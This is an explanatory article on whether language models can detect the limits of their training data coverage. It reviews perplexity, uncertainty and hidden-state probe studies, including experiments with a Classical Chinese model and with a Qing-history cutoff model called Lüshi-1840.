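# Whether language models can detect the limits of their training data coverage

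## What training data coverage is and what it would mean to detect its limits

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers run a large collection of documents, the training corpus, through a neural network and adjust the network's internal numbers until it predicts those documents well. Unless the finished model has a search engine or some other tool, everything it can state about the world comes from that corpus. Coverage is the amount of text a corpus contains about a given subject, fact, period or language. It is uneven, with millions of sentences about some people, a handful about others and none about nearly everyone who ever lived. The many names and facts that each appear only a few times make up the long tail.

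When a question goes beyond a model's training data, the model still answers, often with a hallucination, which is a fluent and plausible statement that is false. A reliable sign of thin coverage would let a developer make the model decline such questions or look the answer up. It would also help outsiders work out what the training data contains when its owner keeps it secret.

Three chemists illustrate these distinctions. Marie Curie is famous, and any large corpus contains a lot about her. Ellen Gleditsch, a Norwegian who worked in Curie's laboratory, is the subject of a few encyclopedia articles and biographies, so a web corpus probably contains a little about her. Sigrun Havelstrand is an invented name, so no corpus should contain anything about her.

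### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. "Curie" may be a single token, while "Gleditsch" probably breaks into several. At each step of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the network to give slightly more probability to the token that actually came next. The procedure has no step for recording facts or counting documents. If a model can name Curie's birthplace, it is because learning it helped predict sentences about her.

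Surprisal measures how badly a model predicted a single token. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in bits. A token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, since −log₂(1/8) = 3, and a token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0. Perplexity measures this over a whole passage, and is two raised to the average surprisal per token. If four successive tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4, their surprisals would be 1, 3, 2 and 2 bits. The average would be 2 bits and the perplexity 4, as if the model had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens.

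A base model has had this training and no other. The chatbots that most people use are instruction-tuned, which means their developers trained a base model further on examples of questions with good answers, often including examples of declining to answer. This difference affects any test that relies on what a model writes about its own ignorance. When a base model produces "I don't know", it is continuing a document in which those words are likely. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a small model trained only on Classical Chinese, whose phrases of doubt followed the rhetorical habits of the corpus. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) gave 20 models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, and the instruction-tuned models flagged the unanswerable ones better than their base versions did. But the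 unanswerable questions were ones like "Are we alone in the universe?", which no corpus could settle. Recognising such questions is a different skill from detecting that the training data contained nothing about Gleditsch.

### Coverage and knowledge

Even when a corpus is public and researchers can search it, its coverage is hard to measure because one fact can be worded in many ways. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) looked up the wording of test questions in the open RedPajama corpus and found that many sequences of four or more units never occur there verbatim. A search for exact strings will undercount facts, since a corpus might lack the sentence "Gleditsch was born in Mandal" but call her "a native of Mandal".

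Coverage also differs from knowledge, since a model can be trained on a text and still be unable to answer questions about it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model usually supplies it when given the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared. It counts a fact as known only if the model usually gets it right in four separate questions, two asking for the answer and two asking for the subject. The strongest of the 13 models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without extra reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Rarity reduced recall far more than encoding. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited, but it could directly recall only 63.3% and 84.6% of those encoded facts, respectively.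 So a model might well complete the encyclopedia's sentence about Gleditsch correctly but be unable to answer when asked which radiochemist came from Mandal.

The opposite mismatch also occurs, and Calderon and colleagues classify it separately as inference without encoding. A model with no text about Gleditsch's origins could still guess Norway from her name. It would presumably guess Norway for Havelstrand too. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of coverage when it is easy to guess.

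Researchers disagree about how much of what models get wrong is missing from them. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English, with eight attempts each. They classed 67–93% of the facts as unknown, depending on model and language. They interpret this as missing knowledge because, for 91–98% of the unknown facts, none of the eight attempts gave the right answer. But they did not show the models the original passages, which is how Calderon and colleagues found many facts that were encoded but unreachable. However, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues also used smaller models and more local facts, and Calderon and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma 3 model failed to encode 85% of facts, compared with 23% for the largest, so both accounts may be right about the models they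 tested.

Extensive coverage of a topic also does not guarantee that what the model learns about it is true. If the corpus repeats a falsehood often enough, the model will learn it as it would learn anything else. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) points out that hallucination detectors treat such learned errors as cases of low uncertainty.

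### Why spread-out probabilities do not reveal ignorance

A model's next-token predictions are the obvious place to look for signs of thin coverage, but a model may divide its probability among many tokens for two reasons. It may lack the relevant knowledge. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more or better training could in principle remove. Or several continuations may really be possible. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of training removes. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two with a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" leaves little doubt about what comes next, so a model that spreads its probability widely there lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", even a perfectly informed model would spread its probability over many tokens.

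Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give the distinction a mathematical form. Let p be the model's distribution over possible answers, grouped by meaning, and let p* be the true distribution. Then

total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The aleatoric part is the entropy H(p*), the average surprisal that remains even for someone who has the true distribution. The epistemic part is the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra surprisal from using p in place of p*.

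Suppose a user asks for one component of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs. Tomov and colleagues estimate the true distribution of answers as 35% heat, 36% fuel and 29% oxygen. A model that gives each answer a probability of one third has an entropy of 1.58 bits and an epistemic uncertainty of less than 0.01 bits. Now suppose the same model divides its probability equally among Norway, Sweden and Denmark when asked for Gleditsch's country of birth. The entropy is again 1.58 bits, but only one answer is true, so all 1.58 bits are epistemic.

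This difficulty arises for any prediction p over K answers. If the true distribution equals p, the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If the true distribution instead puts all its probability on the answer that is least likely under p, the epistemic uncertainty is at least log K, because p gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K. Since p is the same in both cases, no formula that takes only p as input can distinguish them.

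Entropy is still useful when a question has exactly one right answer. A model that spreads its probability over many answers cannot have put much on the right one, and Tomov and colleagues prove that high entropy then implies high epistemic uncertainty. Low entropy is a weaker guide even for these questions, because a model can be confidently wrong, as it might be about Havelstrand's nationality. On questions with several valid answers, Tomov and colleagues found that the usual uncertainty scores did little better than chance. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline after rewriting the same questions in three ways, so that the uncertainty came from missing knowledge, several acceptable answers or vague wording. Studies of coverage therefore work best with questions that have one right answer, such as those about birthplaces and dates.

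### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

The impossibility proof applies to the model's final prediction, which comes after many intermediate computations. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a long vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer reads this vector and adds its own results to it, so information can accumulate from one layer to the next. The model then converts the last vector into next-token probabilities. The middle layers could hold information about a name that has no obvious effect on the output.

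A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's hidden states. To build one for coverage, a researcher would record the hidden states for many names like Curie's and many like Havelstrand's, label them, and fit a weight to each number in the vector so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The researcher would then test whether the same weights separate names not used in the fitting. Because the vectors encode many properties, a probe may succeed by using one other than coverage. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would write working code, and found that prompt length alone predicted this better than chance.

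The usual measure is AUROC, often shortened to AUC, which is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With ten uncovered and ten covered names there are 100 pairs, and if the uncovered name gets the higher score in 90 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on how common the two groups are, so if only one name in a thousand is uncovered, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 may still raise mostly false alarms.

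Probes can detect signs that a model lacks knowledge, but the cause need not be a gap in training data coverage. Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes on a small model to predict, for tokens where it was unsure, whether a much larger model would be confident. The probes reached AUROCs above 0.9, with controls for the small model's own entropy. But the two models shared their training data, so a fact absent from the corpus would leave both unsure, and the method would group it with questions that have no fixed answer. The probes detected what a larger model could have learned from the same text, which is closer to a limit of capacity than of coverage.

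### Three questions that need different evidence

Testing whether a model's internal signals differ between covered and uncovered subjects requires subjects whose coverage is known, groups that match in other respects, and a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states) that works on new examples. Training cutoffs, the dates after which a corpus should contain no text, offer one way to find subjects with known coverage. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared BBC headlines from 2020, which Llama 2 had very likely seen, with headlines from 2024, after its release. Their probe told the two sets apart with about 80% accuracy. The researchers matched the sets for length and general meaning, but news from different years still differs in its subjects. A stricter control would repeat the test on a model trained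 on both years. If a probe separated the headlines there as well, it would be detecting the date of the news rather than whether the model had been trained on it.

Aijaz and colleagues tested whether facts a model knows can be distinguished from facts it doesn't, which is a question about knowledge, and got AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.95 in three models. Question length alone gave at most 0.58, and the subject's popularity at most 0.60. However, they only compared facts that the model got right at least three-quarters of the time with facts that it never got right, and Gleditsch would often fall in between.

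Even an accurate probe cannot show whether the model uses the signal. The researcher supplied the probe's labels and chose its weights, and the model's later layers may not combine the same numbers in the same way. For example, "Havelstrand" might leave a distinctive trace merely because it breaks into an unusual string of tokens, and a probe could detect that trace even if no later computation depended on it. Showing that the model uses the signal requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the hidden state along the direction in question, leaves the rest alone as far as possible, and checks whether the output changes, for instance from an invented biography to an admission of ignorance.

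Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show that the features a probe relies on can differ greatly from those that influence a model's answers. They split the hidden states of a model that judged statements true or false into thousands of component features, then ranked these by their weight in a truth probe and by their influence on the model's answer. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Removing features that were on both lists flipped 13–27% of the answers, while removing the same number that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%. A failed probe also does not prove that a signal is absent. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf in which, for 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, an internal vector steered the output although three decoding methods had failed to find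 the answer in it.

A model's written answers are another kind of evidence, and they can differ from what probes find in its hidden states. In the study by Aijaz and colleagues, the best probe result came from Llama 3.1 on a mixture of Arabic and English questions. Yet the model hedged on 51.5% of the facts it did not know in Arabic and on only 5.0% of those it did not know in English.

**Can an outsider map coverage?** Mapping coverage from outside requires no internal signal. If a model gives Havelstrand a different career each time someone asks, an observer can infer a gap even if nothing inside the model registers one. The observer can also pool thousands of answers, compare several models and consult reference works, which the model cannot do while composing a single reply. Statisticians can try to estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next item drawn from a source is absent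 from the sample. An outside map still needs to be checked against a searchable corpus. Aijaz and colleagues found that models from different families fail on largely the same facts, which is consistent with a gap common to all their corpora, but they had no corpora to compare and describe their evidence as a "behavioral signature".

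## Surprise as a signal in a model trained only on Classical Chinese

Another way to know which subjects a model's training data covers is to train a new model on a corpus with clear limits. Jiuting Chen and colleagues did this in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* with Classical Chinese, the written language of Chinese scholars and officials from antiquity until the early 20th century. They tested whether the model assigned a lower probability to invented history than to real history, and whether its answers ever expressed ignorance.

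Their corpus combines 15,687 works, including histories, Confucian classics, Buddhist sutras and medical books, with about 345,000 poems and part of the *Zizhi Tongjian*, a famous chronicle. After they removed all English letters and Arabic numerals, it contained 1.56 billion tokens. They used it to train a base model with 318 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is very small by current standards.

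### Real, fabricated and half-true history

The main experiment used three groups of 92 prompts, worded like entries in a chronicle. The real prompts describe real events, such as the general Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi in 121 BC. The fabricated prompts describe invented events, such as Emperor Taizong sending the general Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire. The semi-fabricated prompts add an invented act to a real event. In one, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination in 1057, as he did, and then presents the art of flying.

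Chen and colleagues measured the perplexity of each prompt. It averaged 31.3 for the real events, 74.7 for the fabricated ones and 132.8 for the semi-fabricated ones, so the two invented groups scored 2.39 and 4.24 times as high as the real one. A base-2 logarithm converts the ratio of perplexities into a difference in average surprisal:

log₂(74.7 / 31.3) = log₂ 2.39 ≈ 1.26 bits per token.

The model gave a typical token in a fabricated prompt about 42% of the probability it gave one in a real prompt. For semi-fabricated prompts, the difference from real prompts is 2.08 bits, which corresponds to about 24% of the probability. These conversions are rough because averaging perplexities gives extra weight to the least predictable prompts.

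If the real and fabricated groups did not differ, a gap this large would turn up less than once in ten billion experiments. But the groups overlap a lot, with standard deviations of 26.3, 52.5 and 94.4, each more than two-thirds of its group's average. If the scores followed bell curves, which they probably do only loosely, perplexity would separate real from fabricated prompts with an AUROC of about 0.77, and real from semi-fabricated ones with about 0.85. These results are good evidence that the groups differ, but perplexity is a poor basis for judging a single sentence. In a small early version of the test, the real event from the Tang dynasty scored 27.1 and the fabricated one 23.9.

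The finding that the gap grew during training comes only from that early version, which had three prompts per group. The ratio of fabricated to real rose from 1.21 to 1.50 over seven saved copies of the model. With so few prompts, even the final difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

Chen and colleagues searched the corpus to check that the model had not simply memorised the real prompts. No complete prompt appeared more than once, but parts of them did. "Huo Qubing marched out from Longxi" appears 40 times, while the phrase for conquering the Arabs never appears. They conclude that the model combines facts instead of reciting text, but recitation is a plausible explanation for the Huo Qubing prompt, because its most informative phrase is repeated so often. This hardly matters for detecting coverage, since a memorised phrase is still evidence that the corpus contained it.

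A more serious gap is that the experiment includes no true events missing from the corpus, such as one known only from a recently excavated inscription. Low probability can mean that the corpus contains nothing about an event, or that it contains a lot of text that conflicts with it. The histories cover Li Jing extensively, which may be why a campaign against the Arabs gets a low probability. The fabricated prompts therefore test whether the model can tell false history from true history more directly than they test whether it detects that text is missing.

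### Why real people in invented acts score highest

Half-true sentences scored higher than wholly false ones, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the way people and events occur together in the corpus. The opening of the Su Shi prompt resembles many texts about him, so the model can concentrate its probability on what usually follows in such texts, perhaps a rank or an official post, and assign very little to the art of flying. After a less familiar opening, the probability would be more spread out, and an odd continuation would add fewer bits of surprise.

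The prompts do not fit this account very well. Li Jing, Su Shi and the Han dynasty envoy Zhang Qian were all real people. Zhang Qian also presents the art of flying, in a prompt that Chen and colleagues class as fabricated because he never made the journey it describes. The two groups of prompts differ in whether the central event happened, and both include real people.

The strangeness of the invented acts may explain part of the result. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 phrases with several possible endings, such as baking a cake inside an oven (probable), an airfryer (improbable) or a freezer (impossible). In models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible endings, even after the researchers controlled for how often the endings occur in a large corpus. By the same pattern, presenting the art of flying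 would have high surprisal with almost anyone as the subject, however much text about them the corpus contains.

Two of the semi-fabricated prompts in the Chinese study begin with the admiral Zheng He's real voyage of 1405. The model's perplexity is 133.7 when he returns with the art of flight and 41.8 when he brings the emperor a telescope. Both stories are false and involve the same man, so the difference must come from the invented act and its wording. A third prompt describes a phoenix landing on the altar during Emperor Wu's sacrifice at Mount Tai. Its perplexity is only 19.9, lower than the 27.1 for Li Jing's real campaign against the Turks, probably because Chinese histories report many such omens.

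A better test of the paper's explanation would attribute the same mundane, invented act, such as presenting an essay on the salt tax, to both Su Shi and someone the corpus barely mentions. If the explanation is right, the sentence about Su Shi should still have the higher perplexity.

### Phrases of ignorance

In the second half of the study, Chen and colleagues generated 30 to 50 continuations of each question and searched them for Classical Chinese expressions of doubt, such as 不知 ("do not know") and 未闻 ("have not heard"). If the model's text reflected gaps in its training data, these expressions should be more common after questions on subjects missing from the corpus. They were less common, appearing in 3.5% of samples for uncovered questions and 8.3% for covered ones.

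The paper calls this a "humility paradox" and traces it to imperial court etiquette. Ministers in the histories often open with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. The model reproduces the formula when a question resembles the ones ministers answered. A question about the internet doesn't resemble those, and the model continued it with text that reads like a Qing dynasty order about manufacturing.

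Chen and colleagues treat the reversal as only suggestive. Its p-value of 0.023 comes from a test that compares the two rates at seven points in training and assumes the measurements are independent. The measurements came from successive copies of one model, so they were bound to resemble each other. Chen and colleagues also did not correct for the number of tests they ran.

The researchers acknowledge that the keyword count is a further weakness. Their list includes 或曰 ("some say"), which often introduces another opinion, and 安知 ("how could one know"), which often opens a rhetorical question. The count treats the minister's formula as doubt even when a full answer follows, and it misses any admission of ignorance phrased in other words. The two percentages therefore mostly measure vocabulary, though they do show that the model did not use stock phrases for ignorance much more often on subjects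 its training data didn't cover.

### The same tests in English and Japanese

Chen and colleagues repeated both tests on GPT-2, a family of English base models that OpenAI trained on web pages, and on Japanese models that the company rinna trained on Wikipedia and other web text. They wrote 30 prompts per group in each language. Perplexities are not comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently, so the useful comparisons are within each row.

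| Model | Parameters | Real | Fabricated | Semi-fabricated | Doubt, covered | Doubt, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318M | 31.3 | 74.7 | 132.8 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 26.6 | 45.1 | 68.2 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355M | 16.4 | 34.4 | 53.2 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 12.0 | 29.7 | 45.4 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558M | 10.2 | 25.7 | 39.5 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
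| rinna Small | 110M | 251.8 | 138.3 | 136.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rinna Medium | 336M | 122.0 | 94.7 | 83.9 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| rinna 1B | 1,303M | 38.9 | 61.1 | 66.4 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Fabricated items had higher surprise than real ones in all four GPT-2 models, as in the Chinese model, and the ratio between the two rose with model size from 1.70 to 2.51. The two smaller Japanese models showed the reverse, although neither reversal was statistically significant. The largest Japanese model showed the expected gap, with a ratio of 1.57 (p = 0.027), but this is modest support because the study made sixteen such comparisons.

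The paper suggests that a model needs a certain size before it encodes history, and that the Japanese corpora contained less history to begin with. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 Small shows the gap with 124 million parameters, while rinna Medium does not with 336 million, slightly more than the Chinese model has. Wording may matter too. The real Japanese prompts contain many names of battles and commanders, while in one invented prompt the Great Buddha of Nara gets up and walks around the city. For a weak model, a rare name may add more bits of surprisal than an absurd event described in common words.

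None of the models expressed significantly more doubt about uncovered subjects. GPT-2 XL completed "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people". The question sets were small (10 covered and 20 uncovered questions in English, and five of each in Japanese), so the tests could have missed a modest difference.

### Other causes of high perplexity

Before this study, *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (2020) proposed perplexity as an indicator of false claims, but only for a model that has first received relevant evidence in its input. A true claim should then share words with the evidence and be easier to predict. Without the evidence, anything that makes a sentence unusual raises its perplexity.

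Unusual words alone can raise perplexity. In *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025), researchers rewrote a set of logic problems with nonsense words but kept the logic the same. Perplexity rose from about 10 to about 30, a larger proportional increase than from real to fabricated Chinese history. Ordinary words in an unusual combination have a similar effect. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, calls this the "capybara problem", after a prompt asking for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The resulting text has high perplexity whether a person or a machine wrote it.

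An impossible claim can also get a lower surprise score than a possible one. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 base models on pairs of sentences that differed in one word. One pair had an unlikely sentence, in which an explorer gives a car a parking ticket, and an impossible one, in which a brake does. "Brake" is related to cars, however. On pairs of this kind, no model did better than chance, and results were often worse. Mandarin sentences gave the same result, and performance did not improve with size in a separate family of models with up to 12 billion parameters. A falsehood made of words that usually occur together can therefore get a low surprise score. This does not contradict Hu and colleagues, whose phrases did not set relatedness against possibility in this way.

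The Chinese results show a similar problem. Chen and colleagues also scored a general set of prompts covered by the training data, which averaged 229, about three times the average for fabricated history. A threshold of 50, chosen to separate real from fabricated events, would flag much ordinary Classical Chinese as unfamiliar, and a threshold above 229 would miss most of the fabrications. The historical prompts score low because they all use common patterns of dates, titles and names, whether or not the events are real.

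Length and format probably also affect the scores. The bare question "What is the internet?" scored 4,303.5, but "Can water burn?" also scored high, at 2,420.3, even though the corpus certainly covers water and fire. "Someone asked: what is artificial intelligence? The answer:" scored only 65. Its framing is a stock formula in Chinese scholarship, and the predictable tokens lower the average.

English text had an average perplexity of 28,129, worse than the 16,000 a model would get by assigning the same probability to every token in the tokenizer's 16,000-token vocabulary. The tokenizer had no English words, so it broke the text into single bytes, the units in which computers store characters. The model had seen no English letters in training. The score correctly marks English as outside the corpus, but the alphabet alone is enough to show that, and the score can't be used to tell whether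 the model lacks the facts in the text.

Averaging can also hide an error completely. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied models that copy strings of zeros and ones. They proved that if a language model of a common type copies some endless string with complete certainty, it copies other strings wrongly while their perplexity approaches 1, the lowest possible value. The wrong digit raises perplexity less as the string gets longer. The same arithmetic applies to writing history, though that is a very different task from copying digits. A false date that adds 10 bits to the total for a 30-token sentence raises the average by a third of a bit and the perplexity by 26%. Perplexity ordinarily varies much more than that among the real Chinese prompts.

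A known remedy for some of these problems is to add a baseline classifier that never consults the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined eight datasets that researchers use to test whether a method can tell a model's training texts from other texts. On all eight, simple classifiers of this kind beat the best published methods that did consult a model. On a set of old and new Wikipedia pages, a classifier that looked only at which words occurred identified 94.7% of the old pages while mislabeling 5% of the new ones, compared with 43.2% for the best published method. The Chinese study has no such baseline. If a word-counting program could sort the study's prompts into real and invented, the model's perplexity might reflect the same differences in vocabulary.

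Researchers could better control for word frequency with matched prompts, swapping generals between real campaigns so that every name and every campaign occurs in both a true and a false sentence. Yearly averages of surprise over many dated texts also depend less on the wording of any one sentence.

### Whether "I don't know" can come from prediction alone

Chen and colleagues go well beyond their evidence when they conclude that a model does not learn to say "I don't know" from language modelling and needs explicit training to do so. They interpret high perplexity as a sign that the model knows it is ignorant but fails to say so. However, they measured perplexity on prompts they had written themselves. When the model makes something up, it samples from continuations to which it assigns fairly high probability, so the made-up text need not have high perplexity.

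A base model also would not be expected to report its own ignorance, because a document that opens with "The population of Mars is approximately" will almost always go on to give a number. A fairer test would begin the prompt with several example questions, some answered and others met with an admission that the writer doesn't know. It would then check whether the model's own admissions of ignorance match the subjects missing from its training data. The prompts that Chen and colleagues print contain no such examples.

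Base models show uncertainty in a form that a keyword search cannot find. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models they tested, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly. If the top answer made up 70% of the samples, it was right about 70% of the time. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

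Their explanation is that ordinary training penalizes false confidence. Suppose answers the model gives 70% of the time were right only 60% of the time. Lowering their probability would improve the model's predictions, so training should push it in that direction, provided the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing. A reader cannot see this spread from a single reply. The questions were trivia and mathematics, so the result may not extend to subjects entirely missing from the training data.

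The other difficulty is that the largest model in the Chinese study has only 1.56 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues concede that models of 7 billion or more might behave differently, but consider it unlikely because they saw no trend across the sizes they tested. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on how models assess their own knowledge, is more cautious, noting that the evidence on size comes from a few results on either models under 9 billion parameters or commercial models whose size is secret.

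*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from larger base models. It compared Llama 3.1 base models with versions that had gone through successive stages of further training, using a second language model rather than a list of phrases to judge whether each response declined to give a definite answer. In most categories, abstention rose with further training, as Chen and colleagues would predict. But on questions that left out necessary context, it fell sharply from the level of the 8-billion-parameter base model, so that base model must already have been abstaining on some of them.

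This is weak evidence against the claim. The judge was right on 88% of a sample of responses from instruction-tuned models, and it may do worse on the rambling text that base models often produce. Asking a question with missing context is also a different test from asking about a subject the training data doesn't cover, and a base model could be imitating people who ask for more details. It is much less controversial that further training can help. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) taught instruction-tuned models to hedge in line with how much their own answers varied, in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*.

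## Locating the end of a corpus from surprise year by year

Chen and colleagues had to invent events to get subjects that their corpus did not cover. This is unnecessary with a vintage model, which is trained only on text from before a set year, because its corpus should contain nothing about later events. Researchers have built vintage models mainly to study the past without hindsight, but the models are also good for testing coverage. A chronicle's entries for 1790 and 1870 can share a compiler, a style and a stock of official titles. If the model's cutoff falls between those years, the entries differ mainly in whether the corpus could have covered the year. Thin coverage is therefore a plausible cause if surprisal rises after the cutoff.

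### Dating a model from Wikipedia revisions

The method grew out of attempts to estimate when the training data of ordinary models ends. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each version's perplexity under several open models. They called the month whose versions had the lowest perplexity a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

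For models trained on the Pile, a public corpus with a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, the surprise curve reached its lowest point in March 2020. For RedPajama, whose corpus included a copy from March 2023, it did so in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that recent web crawls contain many old copies of Wikipedia pages, and that deduplication programs miss copies that differ slightly. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's corpus were versions from before 2023. The curve's lowest point therefore shows which period supplied most of the text, which can be years before the newest document.

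### The probe in steps

*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) applied a related method to Classical Chinese. Its base model, also called Lüshi-1840, has 983 million parameters and was trained from scratch on 12,262 books (1.28 billion characters) that Liu selected as written before 1840, the conventional start of modern Chinese history.

The probe requires a text that covers the years before and after 1840 and is absent from the corpus. Liu used the imperial annals in the *Qingshi gao*, a draft history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927. The text covers 1645 to 1911 in 3,025 paragraphs. Because it was compiled after the cutoff, the model should not have been trained on any of it, but may have learned about the earlier events from other books.

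Liu then measured the model's surprisal in bits per character, which allows comparison between models that divide text into tokens differently. Lüshi-1840 averaged 4.06 bits per character on the entries for 1736–1820 and 6.11 on those for 1841–1911.

The later entries might simply be harder to predict, so the next step divides these scores by those of a modern model. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, averaged 4.36 and 4.60 bits on the same entries. Dividing gives Lüshi-1840's relative surprisal in each period, and dividing the later value by the earlier one gives the post/pre ratio:

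(6.11 / 4.60) ÷ (4.06 / 4.36) ≈ 1.33 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 1.43.

Liu's main figure counts all entries from 1645 to 1820 as the earlier period, which lowers the ratio to 1.38, with a 95% interval of 1.33 to 1.44. Four modern general-purpose models, scored the same way, had ratios between 0.99 and 1.01. These models serve as a control because their training data covers both periods. Ji and colleagues' comparison of old and new BBC headlines lacked this kind of control. Using other modern models as the divisor hardly changed the result for Lüshi-1840.

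The comparison with modern models does not show that the cutoff caused the whole rise. A small model trained on a collection that included the *Qingshi gao* had a ratio of 1.09, even though it had the lowest surprisal of any model on that text. The later entries seem to be harder for models trained on old Chinese, perhaps because of newer names and vocabulary.

Variant characters also affect the comparison. Lüshi-1840's corpus nearly always writes a common character as 爲, while the test text uses 為, which is twice as frequent in the entries before 1820 as in those after 1840. Such differences raised surprisal more in the earlier period and partly hid the effect. The ratio was 1.34 before Liu converted the test text to the corpus's conventions.

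### Adding the later records back

A better test is to change only the corpus. Liu trained three smaller models, each with 294 million parameters, using the same design and training schedule. One was trained on the corpus that ends in 1840. Another, the extended model, was trained on that corpus plus 34.3 million characters of later text, an increase of only 2.7%. More than half of the added text was court records for the reigns from 1821 onward, and the rest was 113 books from 1841–1911.

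The addition cut the post/pre ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, removing about half of the excess over 1. Dividing one model's scores by the other's also removes the modern model from the calculation. From the 1360s to the 1810s, the two models' scores differed by at most 2% in any decade. In the 1820s, where the added court records begin, the model without them had 7% higher surprisal. The difference was 9% in the 1830s and 10–20% after that. When Liu trained the 1840 model a second time, the two runs stayed within 3% of each other in every decade, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

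An early version of the extended corpus accidentally left out the court records for 1821–1861. The model trained on it had surprisal 5–10% higher than the final extended model in the 1820s to 1850s, and differed from it by no more than 3% in any other decade. This gap is harder to explain by a general difficulty with later text, because it closes once the records resume.

The extended model's ratio of 1.16 has two possible causes, which Liu could not separate. The model still covers the late Qing more thinly than earlier periods, and Qwen2.5-7B may have learned more about the late Qing than about earlier reigns.

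### Why the boundary appears near 1820

The relative surprisal of the full-sized Lüshi-1840 rises without a jump at 1840. It is 0.88 for the 1770s, 0.95 for the 1790s, 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.45 at the end of the dynasty.

The slope reflects how Chinese official history was written. Court historians compiled the records of a reign after it ended, and those for the reign of 1821–1850 date from 1856. A corpus limited to books from before 1840 therefore lacks the main official record of the 1820s and 1830s, even if it contains poems, letters and medical books from those decades. The annals in the *Qingshi gao* draw largely on these court records, directly or through other compilations.

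Liu measured the overlap as the share of six-character sequences from the annals that occur in the training data. The share was 17% for entries before the 1820s, 13% for the 1820s, 9–10% for the next two decades and 2–4% from the 1850s on. Surprisal rose as the share fell. The probe thus measures how much of the material behind the test text was in the corpus and doesn't measure calendar dates directly. A history of the same years based on private letters could give a different curve.

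This is a drawback for anyone trying to find a cutoff, but it is close to what a test of coverage should measure. However, differences in style can be mistaken for differences in coverage. Liu's third small model had a corpus that ended in 1644, when the Qing took Beijing. On the *Ming tongjian*, a chronicle printed in 1873 that covers 1368–1644, its relative surprisal was between 0.97 and 1.12. On the annals of the *Qingshi gao* from 1645 onward, it was between 1.26 and 1.56. But the model already scored 1.28 on the *Qingshi gao*'s entries for 1616–1643, so the jump comes from switching to a different book, or to the Qing sources behind it, rather than from passing the 1644 cutoff.

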